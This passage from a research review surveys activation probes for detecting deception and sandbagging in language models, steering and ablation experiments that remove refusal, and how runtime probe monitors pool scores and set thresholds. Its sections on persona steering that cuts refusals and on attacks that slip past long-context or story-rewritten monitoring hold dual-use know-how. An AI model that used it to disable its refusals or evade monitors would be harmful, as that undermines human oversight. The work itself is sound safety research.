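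The erasure experiments needed examples from every domain. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find the part of the deception signal that transfers across domains with less data. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. The ordinary probe scored 0.71 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Restricting the probe to about 15 well-chosen principal components of the training activations raised the scores to 0.93 and 0.83.

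Those components were chosen using labeled examples of the target deception, so these figures are upper limits. When a language model instead chose 19 components that seemed likely to generalize, based on the training examples at each component's extremes, the scores were 0.88 and 0.66. The ordinary probe relied mostly on components that did not transfer, although the same data contained better ones.

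### Assistant training and steering

Sycophantic lies seem to become more distinct from other falsehoods when developers turn a base model into an assistant. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models.

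They did not test that explanation, and the shift is somewhat uncertain. In Qwen models, it appeared only when they constrained the probes' weights more strongly. They also trained new probes for each model, so a difference in scores could come from the probes instead of the representations. Jayabahu found that retraining probes can change scores greatly, even when the model's weights stay the same. When he trained a new probe for each of 14 versions of a prompt, the AUROCs ranged from 0.08 to 1.00, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.00.

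Ying and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B along the directions they had isolated, and measured the difference in log-probability between correct and wrong answers on 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, because it made the wrong answers more likely too. Ying and colleagues propose that general directions may be good for monitoring but not for steering.

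The test favored directions for factual truth because all the questions were factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so even a specific direction has to match the task to be good for steering.

### Matching the probe to the deception

If lies differ this much, a developer could use several specialized probes instead of a universal one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* with *instruction-pair probes*. They gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements under an honest and a dishonest instruction, and trained a probe to classify which instruction was present. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the remaining text usually didn't show whether the statement was true ("The blue whale is the…"). This should push the probe toward detecting intent instead of falsehood.

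The instruction pairs covered 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. Other pairs varied only the general wording. The table shows the average AUROC on ten deception datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 0.797 | 0.108 |

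The gain was largest when pressure from its role led a model to contradict facts it knew. In these cases, the standard probe scored 0.374, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, a model prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX. The probe for overt lies did not flag the answer as deceptive, but the standard probe did, possibly because a loyal spokesperson would have lied.

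Picking the best of many probes in hindsight would produce some gain even if the type of deception didn't matter. To check for this effect, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are mostly real.

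It is less clear that the type of deception explains them. On artificial datasets made for each of the 16 types, the matching probe ranked in the top three in eight cases, compared with three expected by chance. Many of the probes also gave similar scores. Those for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85. The 16 probes fell into only four groups, one of which contained a single probe.

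Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes detect intent instead of content. But these percentages depend on how widely they varied each factor, and they tried only three layers in Gemma. The result shows that badly worded instructions can ruin a probe, but a probe could be sensitive to the instructions without detecting intent.

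### Spontaneous and instructed lies

Instruction-pair probes are trained on models told to lie, but a monitor mostly needs to catch lies that nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another language model judged whether it had deceived. Luikham also distinguished fabrication (stating something false) from omission (leaving out something important).

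The spontaneous and instructed directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Probes also transferred in both directions:

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

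Luikham stresses that training on spontaneous lies works better than training on instructed ones, but much of that advantage comes from the test sets, because instructed lies are easier to detect. When each probe was tested on the other kind of lie, the spontaneous probe reached 98% of the accuracy of a probe trained on that kind, and the instructed probe reached 96%. The gap was much wider when the probes also had to name the type of lie. Probes trained on instructed lies identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while probes trained on spontaneous lies identified at least 92% of each type of instructed lie.

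The steering results followed a different pattern. Adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, whereas adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect, with a score of 88 compared with 76 for the instructed direction. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect that a spontaneous lie was coming. All of these results come from one model, tested on scenarios that another model wrote.

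### Fabrication, omission and exaggeration

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested which kinds of deception make the best training data for probes on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. They added fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of all three to a standard training set, then tested each probe on four other kinds of lie. The table shows which addition gave the highest AUROC.

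| Lie in the test set | Best addition, early layer | Best addition, later layer |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about what the model is | Exaggeration | Fabrication |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | None | None |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | Fabrication | Omission |
| Denying that it knows hazardous facts | Omission | Omission |

No single type was best throughout, and the mixture was never best. Joint training succeeded for Ying and colleagues, but their joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, while these probes were not. Moustafa and colleagues report no significance tests, so small differences between the additions may be noise.

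Moustafa and colleagues' probes did worst on denials of hazardous knowledge. With fabrications as the added data, most types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19, which means they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. A simpler explanation is that the probes give low scores to "I do not know". Al Zami and colleagues examined the same test in Llama 3.3 70B and found that 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, which were rare among the honest answers, so any probe with that tendency would score far below chance. The score also depends on the layer. Probes trained with one recipe scored 0.11 at layer 20 of Llama and 0.94 at layer 40.

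To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They first tried directions that contrast deceptive personas with honest ones, some of which included characters who feign ignorance. These directions scored about 0.72, but random directions scored as high as 0.73.

They then built a *knowledge direction* from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same scripted denial followed every question. This direction scored 0.79 on the identical sentences in Llama and 0.84 in Mistral. It barely beat random directions in Qwen and failed in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

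The knowledge direction may track whether the model knows the answer, which would make it a measure of belief instead of deceptive manner. It could also reflect differences between the questions, since the lies and the honest denials came from different questions. Al Zami and colleagues combined the knowledge direction with the persona direction, reasoning that a lie about knowledge requires both knowing the answer and acting as if one didn't. Across several kinds of lie, the combination transferred better than the persona direction alone in Mistral and Qwen, about equally well in Llama, and worse in Gemma.

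## Can one mode be changed without changing the others?

Steering or ablating one mode usually changes others too, and the angle between two modes' directions is a poor predictor of how much the other will change. Some modes are partial exceptions. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues steered praise and agreement fairly independently in the Qwen models.

### Ablating one kind of refusal and measuring another

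Sharma and colleagues tried to explain such side effects geometrically. They collected 100 requests in each of five categories that models tend to refuse: harmful content, copyrighted material, explicit sexual content, deception (such as phishing), and other policy violations. Their procedure has five steps:

1. *Contrast vectors.* They give the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. They then subtract one final-token activation from the other.
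2. *Decision margin.* They give the request again with a standard instruction to begin the answer with REFUSE or COMPLY. The margin is the log-probability of REFUSE minus that of COMPLY.
3. *Decision subspace.* They pool the contrast vectors from all categories, run a principal component analysis, and pick the two components that correlate best with the margin.
4. *Category subspaces.* They remove the decision subspace from the contrast vectors, take the top two components of what is left in each category, and measure the overlap between categories.
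5. *Ablation.* They ablate one category's subspace while the model processes requests from another category, and record how the margin changes. Here they use subspaces that still contain the decision signal.

They remove the decision signal before measuring overlap because every category contains it. If all five contrasts move the activations toward refusing, the subspaces will overlap even if the categories have nothing else in common. Removing the signal lowered the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, but raised it slightly in Gemma 2 9B (from 0.25 to 0.27) and Mistral 7B (from 0.30 to 0.33). Of these three models, the signal had therefore inflated the average only in Llama.

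The true overlaps are higher than these figures because the estimates are noisy. When Sharma and colleagues recomputed a category's subspace from resampled prompts, the average overlap between estimates was only 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral. The averages between different categories at the same layer were 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31, so in Mistral two different categories overlapped almost as much as two estimates of the same category.

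The ablations had broad side effects. The table shows the change in Gemma's decision margin at one late layer. A change of −0.7 halves the odds that the model refuses, and a change of −6.7 divides them by about 800.

| Subspace ablated | Policy | Deception | Harmful | Sexual | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | −8.2 | −7.8 | −6.7 | −7.8 | −8.7 |
| Deception | −7.9 | −7.9 | −7.0 | −7.6 | −7.3 |
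| Harmful | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Sexual | +0.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Copyright | +3.4 | +3.1 | +2.9 | +3.2 | +3.8 |

Sharma and colleagues emphasize that the effects of ablation are asymmetric. Ablating the policy subspace lowers the margin on harmful requests by 6.7, but ablating the harmful subspace lowers the margin on policy violations by only 0.2. They describe categories like policy as upstream control points.

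The numbers within each row of the table are similar, so the effect depends mostly on the ablated subspace and much less on the type of request. Ablating the harmful subspace barely affects even harmful requests. A simpler explanation for the asymmetry may be that this subspace contains little of what Gemma uses to decide. If so, the asymmetry doesn't show that one category controls another.

Ablating one category's subspace affected the other categories 91% to 96% as much as the ablated category, averaged over the last 12 layers of the three smaller models. Ablating random subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, so the side effects don't come from ablation in general. Weakening the ablation shrank the intended and unintended effects together. Ablating one direction per category instead of two was more selective but only half as strong.

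Different kinds of refusal therefore overlap geometrically and are not causally separate, at least under this kind of ablation. The experiments did not test whether a probe could distinguish them.

### Why overlap and closeness to the decision both matter

Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain an asymmetric effect by itself. Suppose that a and b are the directions of modes A and B, scaled to length 1, and that the model decides by projecting the activation onto a direction d. If the model is in mode B at strength s, ablating a changes the decision score by

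−s · (a · b) · (a · d)

If it is in mode A at the same strength, ablating b changes the score by

−s · (a · b) · (b · d)

The two formulas differ only in how close the ablated direction is to d. In the earlier three-dimensional example, a was (1, 0, 0) and b was (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let d = a and s = 5. Ablating a lowers the score in mode B by 3, from 3 to 0. Ablating b lowers the score in mode A by 1.8, from 5 to 3.2. Each formula multiplies the overlap between a and b by the overlap between the ablated direction and d, so there is no side effect if either overlap is zero.

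The data fit this account only loosely. Across pairs of categories and layers, the correlation between overlap and side-effect size was 0.43 in Llama 3 8B, 0.16 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.21 in Mistral 7B. Among the larger models, it was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, while Mistral Small 24B showed a different trend.

Closeness to the decision subspace doesn't explain the Gemma table either. The deception subspace had some of the largest effects, although its smallest angle to the decision subspace was 75°. The copyright subspace was the closest, at 37°, but had less than half the effect, and in the opposite direction. For the larger models, Sharma and colleagues report in one place that side effects were stronger at larger angles in several models, and in another that strong effects mostly required small angles. The two quantities help explain how lopsided side effects can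 arise, but nobody can yet use them to predict which ones will occur.

Nearly all of these pairs are categories of refusal. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on eight categories of harmful requests from existing datasets and on sycophancy about five subjects, but they never ablated refusal and measured the effect on sycophancy, or the reverse. They also measured the probability of a one-word label, which may not match what the model would go on to write.

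The sycophancy results are another reason not to rely on overlap to predict how ablating one subspace will affect another mode. In Gemma, the history and science subspaces had an overlap of 0.83, yet ablating the science subspace changed the margin for sycophancy about history by only −0.20. The opinion subspace had an overlap of only 0.33 with the history subspace, but ablating it changed the same margin by −7.82.

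### Personas that suppress refusal

Steering one mode can strongly affect another even when their directions are nearly orthogonal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona, using contrasting instructions and questions that invite an answer without warnings. They computed a refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues. The cosine between the two was −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Yet steering toward the compliant persona cut the refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

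Many of the steered Llama's lost refusals were replaced by degenerate replies rather than useful answers. Of its replies, 42.2% bypassed the refusal and 56.2% were degenerate, a label that covers incoherent text and partial leaks. The refusal rate alone would exaggerate how compliant the model had become, while a standard score for harmful content, at only 7%, would make it look largely safe.

Zhong and Li then ablated the persona direction while still steering. When they did this in the late layer where they had added the persona, Llama's refusal rate returned to 96.8%. This recovery is unsurprising, because the ablation immediately removed what the steering had just added. Ablating the direction in a slightly later layer gives better evidence, since the layers in between had already processed the altered activations. The refusal rate then returned to 85.9%, whereas ablating a random direction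 at the same point left it at 1.6%. Much of the persona's effect must still have depended on that direction in the later layer.

They conclude that the persona acts downstream of refusal, so the model still computes a refusal signal but doesn't express it. Their evidence is that adding the refusal direction at an early layer of the steered Llama barely restored refusals (2.6%), while adding it at late layers raised the rate to between 42.8% and 65.5%. But they had added the persona at a late layer, so it could not have acted any earlier. A persona that comes from the prompt can influence every layer and might interfere at another stage.

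Although the cosines are small, adding the persona could also affect refusal directly. The cosines correspond to overlaps of 0.03 and 0.08, both more than 100 times the chance level. Because they are negative, adding the persona subtracts a little of the refusal direction. Zhong and Li reasonably argue that directions so far from opposite can't simply cancel, but steering strongly along one could still cause a noticeable shift along the other. Steering with only the part of the persona direction perpendicular to refusal would show how much this matters. Lim and colleagues ran that kind of test on abstention, and the effect on refusal remained.

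This evidence suggests that the directions for the compliant persona and refusal are nearly perpendicular, but that changing one can still affect the other. Similarly, ablating one of two perpendicular directions within refusal weakened the other in later layers, so the two were not representationally independent. The compliant direction was also almost perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, so the persona is more than a departure from the default Assistant.

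### Who the model thinks is asking

Refusal also depends on the persona the model attributes to the *user*. *Who's asking?* reports that a model is more likely to answer adversarial queries when it takes the user to be altruistic rather than selfish. Using Patchscopes, a technique for expressing a model's activations in words, the paper found that some user personas led the model to interpret a dangerous query more charitably.

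If so, an altruistic user and a compliant assistant may weaken refusal in different ways. A charitable interpretation changes how harmful the request seems to the model. Zhao and colleagues found that this is distinct from whether the model refuses. In Zhong and Li's account, the compliant persona interferes only after the model has computed a refusal signal.

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* breaks user personas down into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds coherent low-dimensional subspaces for them instead of one generic user direction. User personas are not independent of refusal, because the activation's position along directions in these subspaces predicts whether the model will refuse a particular prompt.

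The user's persona may predict refusal without causing it, because a user who seems malicious is also likely to ask for something harmful, and either could explain why the model declines. Interventions along the same directions changed the profile the model inferred for the user. This is evidence that the directions represent the user, but it doesn't by itself link them to refusal.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) used a logistic regression to test how false refusals depend on the model, the task, the wording of the prompt, and the sociodemographic persona in the prompt. The choice of model mattered most, but some personas also had large effects. Relative to the baseline, naming a *Black* persona raised the log-odds of refusal by 2.62, which multiplies the odds by about 14. Naming a *White* persona raised them by 2.18, and naming a *man* by only 0.06. The regression used only the models'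 outputs, so it can't show whether persona and refusal have separate directions.

### Side effects across many behaviors

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured side effects much more broadly. They steered three models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, toward answering harmful requests, away from hallucination (making things up), or away from bias. They then tested the models on 17 datasets that also covered social behavior, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment. Their entanglement score is the root-mean-square change on every dataset outside the area they steered:

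entanglement = √(mean of (score after steering − score before steering)²)

The score treats improvements and deteriorations alike, and large changes count for more than small ones.

Social behaviors and moral and political judgments changed most. Average entanglement in the most affected of these areas was over 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other models, while reasoning stayed below 2%. In the worst case, a social behavior deteriorated by 76%.

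Steering models to answer harmful requests consistently made them more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations unnecessarily. This suggests that refusal and sycophancy, which Sharma and colleagues did not compare, are not causally separate, at least when researchers suppress refusal. The effects on bias and moral judgment ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen.

Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Conditional steering intervenes only on some prompts, which should limit side effects, but it did not always help. In one conditional steering experiment on hallucination, Llama became partly jailbroken, more openly biased and less moral.

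The averages probably understate the side effects of successful steering, because they include methods that hardly changed the intended behavior. The methods also differed in how selective they were. When Siu and colleagues steered Qwen toward answering harmful requests, two ablation methods produced 4.5 and 9.4 units of intended change per unit of entanglement, while three methods that add a vector produced 0.3 or less. For bias, some of the methods that add a vector did as well as ablation or better, so neither kind is always more selective.

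These experiments test only causal separation. Siu and colleagues did not compare the directions of the behaviors that changed, so we can't tell from their results whether sycophancy rose because its subspace overlaps with refusal's or because later layers connect the two.

### The circuits behind refusal and sycophancy

Steering along a direction can change a behavior even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined this in Qwen 2.5 7B by tracing circuits, sets of connections between the model's components. For each direction, they looked for the earlier connections that set the activation's coordinate along it and the later connections that carry that coordinate's effect to the output.

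Refusal was concentrated in a small part of the model. After the refusal direction was removed from the whole model, restoring 699 of 260,956 earlier connections brought back almost all of the refusal coordinate. In another test, disabling the 3,000 connections that ranked highest for refusal lowered the log-odds of refusing from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the refusal coordinate at one middle layer raised them to 4.1, which reversed 94.2% of the drop.

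Sycophancy was more spread out. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu told the model to be sycophantic in one run and not to be in another, and compared how strongly it preferred stored sycophantic answers over normal ones. They then replaced parts of the sycophantic run's activations with values from the other run.

| Part of the activation replaced | Share of the sycophantic preference removed |
|---|---|
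| Coordinate along the sycophancy direction | 29.7% |
| Everything perpendicular to that direction | 48.5% |
| The whole activation | 80.8% |

Steering along the sycophancy direction still lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and 2,998 later connections carried nearly all of the effect. But much of the difference between the two instructions lay outside that direction. Steering sycophancy this way without disturbing refusal would therefore show only that the direction is causally separate from refusal. The rest of what makes the model sycophantic might still interact with refusal.

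Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu traced the two behaviors separately, and the sizes of the circuits don't show how many connections they share. However, their paper cites Pandey's work on a circuit that sycophancy shares with lying. A shared circuit would make these modes hard to change independently, even if linear probes could tell them apart.

### Steering two traits at once

A developer may want to change two modes together, for example to make a model more humorous and more assertive. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3 8B. Another language model scored how strongly each trait appeared, from 0 to 100, and they compared the scores under joint steering with the highest scores that each trait reached alone. They sorted the pairs into three groups:

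- *Constructive*: both traits score at least 50, and neither loses more than 20 points.
- *Dominant*: one trait scores at least 50, but the other loses more than 20 points.
- *Destructive*: both traits lose more than 20 points.

They also separated *natural* traits, which the model already shows strongly without steering, from *steerable* ones, which it shows less until someone steers it.

| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
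|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Both traits survived in only 37% of the pairs, and every destructive pair combined two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues suggest that natural traits act as anchors. The pattern is partly expected, because a natural trait scores highly without steering and is therefore hard to lose.

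The results show that many traits can't be raised together, but interference between directions is only one possible reason. Some traits, such as *angry* and *agreeable*, are hard to express in the same reply, whatever their directions. Steering two traits at full strength also disturbs the activations more than steering one. Zeng and colleagues did not replace one of the two vectors with a random vector of the same length, so we can't tell how many destructive pairs reflect this general disruption. Their test of causal separation is also demanding, since two modes could interfere at full strength and still be independent under gentler steering.

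### Forcing the directions to be orthogonal

Controlling one trait at a time is fairly easy. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that traits rose steadily with steering strength, excluding settings that made the text much less fluent. Controlling several traits is harder because their directions overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) computed directions for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In four models, three components covered 93% to 96% of the variance among the five directions. Three components would cover 60% to 75% even if the directions were perpendicular and equally long, so the traits do share a subspace, but the overlap is smaller than it looks from the raw figures.

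*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested several ways to separate traits in a Llama and a Mistral model by making their directions orthogonal before steering. Steering one trait still changed the others, even when the directions had no linear overlap left, and full orthogonality could also weaken the steering.

The directions (1, 0, 0) for A and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for B show how this can happen. To make A's direction perpendicular to B's, subtract the part that lies along B:

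(1, 0, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.64, −0.48, 0)

The new vector's component along A's original direction is only 0.64, so the same steering multiplier moves A less. The new vector doesn't change B if later layers read B along (0.6, 0.8, 0). But suppose they read it with (0, 1.25, 0), which is orthogonal to A's original direction. Then the original vector has no effect on B, and making it orthogonal to B's direction introduces a side effect of −0.6 on B.

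Overlap between two vectors can also overstate how much steering along one changes the other behavior. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for *nervous* and *careless* had a correlation of 0.60, yet steering toward nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. This is one hand-picked pair, but the result is the reverse of Zhong and Li's, in which refusal was almost entirely lost even though the cosine was only −0.18.

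Some of the entanglement may come from the examples used to compute the directions. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy with examples written to show only one of the two, but some seemed to show both. Making the two directions orthogonal made the results clearer, but the region for warm but non-sycophantic replies remained almost empty. With so few examples of that combination, it is hard to tell whether the link between warmth and sycophancy comes from the model or the data.

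## How does a monitor read a model's mode at runtime?

A monitor reads activations without changing them, so it avoids the side effects of steering and ablation. A probe scores every token, and a long conversation can contain a million tokens, but whoever runs the monitor needs one decision about whether to let the model continue, stop it, or look more closely. A typical monitor takes activations from one or more layers, scores each token, combines the scores, compares the result with a threshold, and passes doubtful cases to a language model that judges the text.

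Most published evidence about this pipeline comes from probes for harmful requests, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. These probes detect a property of the request, not the model's mode, so a good one should flag the conversation whether the model refuses or complies while playing a character. A monitor for deception, or for drift along the Assistant Axis, would use the same steps, so the engineering lessons should largely carry over, though the accuracy figures may not.

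### Choosing a layer and scoring each token

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. To choose a layer, they trained simple probes at different layers of Llama 3.3 70B and tested each on held-out training examples. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then slowly fell. They used layer 31, which an earlier version of the test had favored. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, simply used the layer halfway through Google's model.

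A monitor can also read every layer instead of choosing one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract information about weapons, a probe on this vector missed roughly 1.4%, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. Using every layer also avoids the risk of picking a bad one, such as the early Llama layer at which one kind of deception probe failed.

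The score for token t is the usual weighted sum, s_t = w · h_t + b, where b is a constant. It takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activation h_t. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that even an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs well under a million arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. Some probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, which outputs y_t. This lets them pick up patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

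### Combining thousands of scores

There are four common ways to turn the scores of n tokens into one number:

- *Mean pooling* averages them: (1/n) · Σ s_t.
- An *exponential moving average* (EMA) updates a running score at each token, e_t = α · s_t + (1 − α) · e_{t−1}, starting from zero. The result is the highest value that e_t reaches.
- *Attention pooling* takes a weighted average, Σ exp(q · y_t)(v · y_t) / Σ exp(q · y_t). The probe learns both vectors: v scores each token, and q sets how much that token counts.
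- *MultiMax* takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned vectors and adds up the results: Σ_k max_t (v_k · y_t).

Probes with attention pooling often use several pairs of q and v, called heads, and add their outputs. Kramár and colleagues also tried a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.

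Suppose a harmful passage of 20 tokens, each scoring 5, sits among 10,000 harmless tokens that score 0. The mean is 100/10,020, or about 0.01, while the maximum is 5. The table compares this passage with a single harmless token that scores 5 by mistake. For attention pooling, suppose also that tokens scoring 5 get about 20 times the weight of the others (q · y_t = 3 instead of 0).

| Pooling method | Harmful passage of 20 tokens | One stray token |
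|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Attention | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Highest moving average (α = 0.5) | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Highest mean of 10 tokens | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Attention pooling only partly prevents dilution. The harmful passage would have scored 4.0 with the same weights and only 100 harmless tokens around it. A probe trained on short texts can therefore look excellent on them but fail on long ones, where thousands of small weights add up.

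The maximum has the opposite weakness, because every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of setting off the alarm. At 100,000 tokens, the chance is 63%, and at a million it is over 99.99%. Real tokens are not independent, so the chance of a false alarm would probably increase more slowly, but it would still increase with the length of the text.

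Kramár and colleagues observed both failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. They then tested the probes on prompts that combined requests with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

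| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.1% |
| Attention in 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
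| Attention probe also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Some of these failures come from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set using only short prompts. With a lower threshold, the mean probe would have caught more long attacks but raised more false alarms on short texts. Training on long texts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The windowed probe did nearly as well without training on long texts, and they chose this probe for their remaining experiments.

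The best pooling method depends on how the property is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling did almost as well as attention pooling on high-stakes conversations, while reading only the last token did worst. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, whereas a harmful request may be one sentence in a long block of code. Behavioral modes probably differ in the same way. Averaging should suit a persona, which affects nearly every sentence of a reply, but a lie may take up only a few words.

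Training a probe to run while the model is writing is also difficult because the label usually covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score each token before the exchange ends. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% score throughout that opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by exp(z_t/τ), divided by the sum of this quantity over all tokens, where z_t is the score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly high scores dominate. Tokens with low scores then barely count, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. Averaging and weighting each lowered the success rate of attacks, and using both lowered it the most.

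### Setting the threshold

AUROC is a poor guide to whether a usable threshold exists. If 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92% score below every harmful case, the AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags 5% or less of the harmless cases misses every harmful one.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar failure with an agent that reads tool results containing planted instructions. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once. The number of tasks is small, and another monitor in the same study did better.

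The difficulty arises partly because Gao counted false alarms per task, whereas researchers often count them per check. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over 10 checks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% over 20. An agent that works for hours may undergo far more checks.

A careful operator sets the threshold using harmless cases that were held out of training. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m such cases. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it, m must be at least 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 1% limit requires 299 cases, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. This guarantee holds only if future cases resemble those used to set the threshold. In Gao's experiment, thresholds intended to give a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20% on the test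 tasks for the two main monitors.

The threshold also depends on the weight given to each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times the weight of a missed attack, and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a legitimate security question. Their weighted error can therefore be low even when a probe misses many attacks. The windowed probe's weighted error was 2.6%, although it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

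### Why most alarms are false

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and chats about mental health. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of monitors made from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

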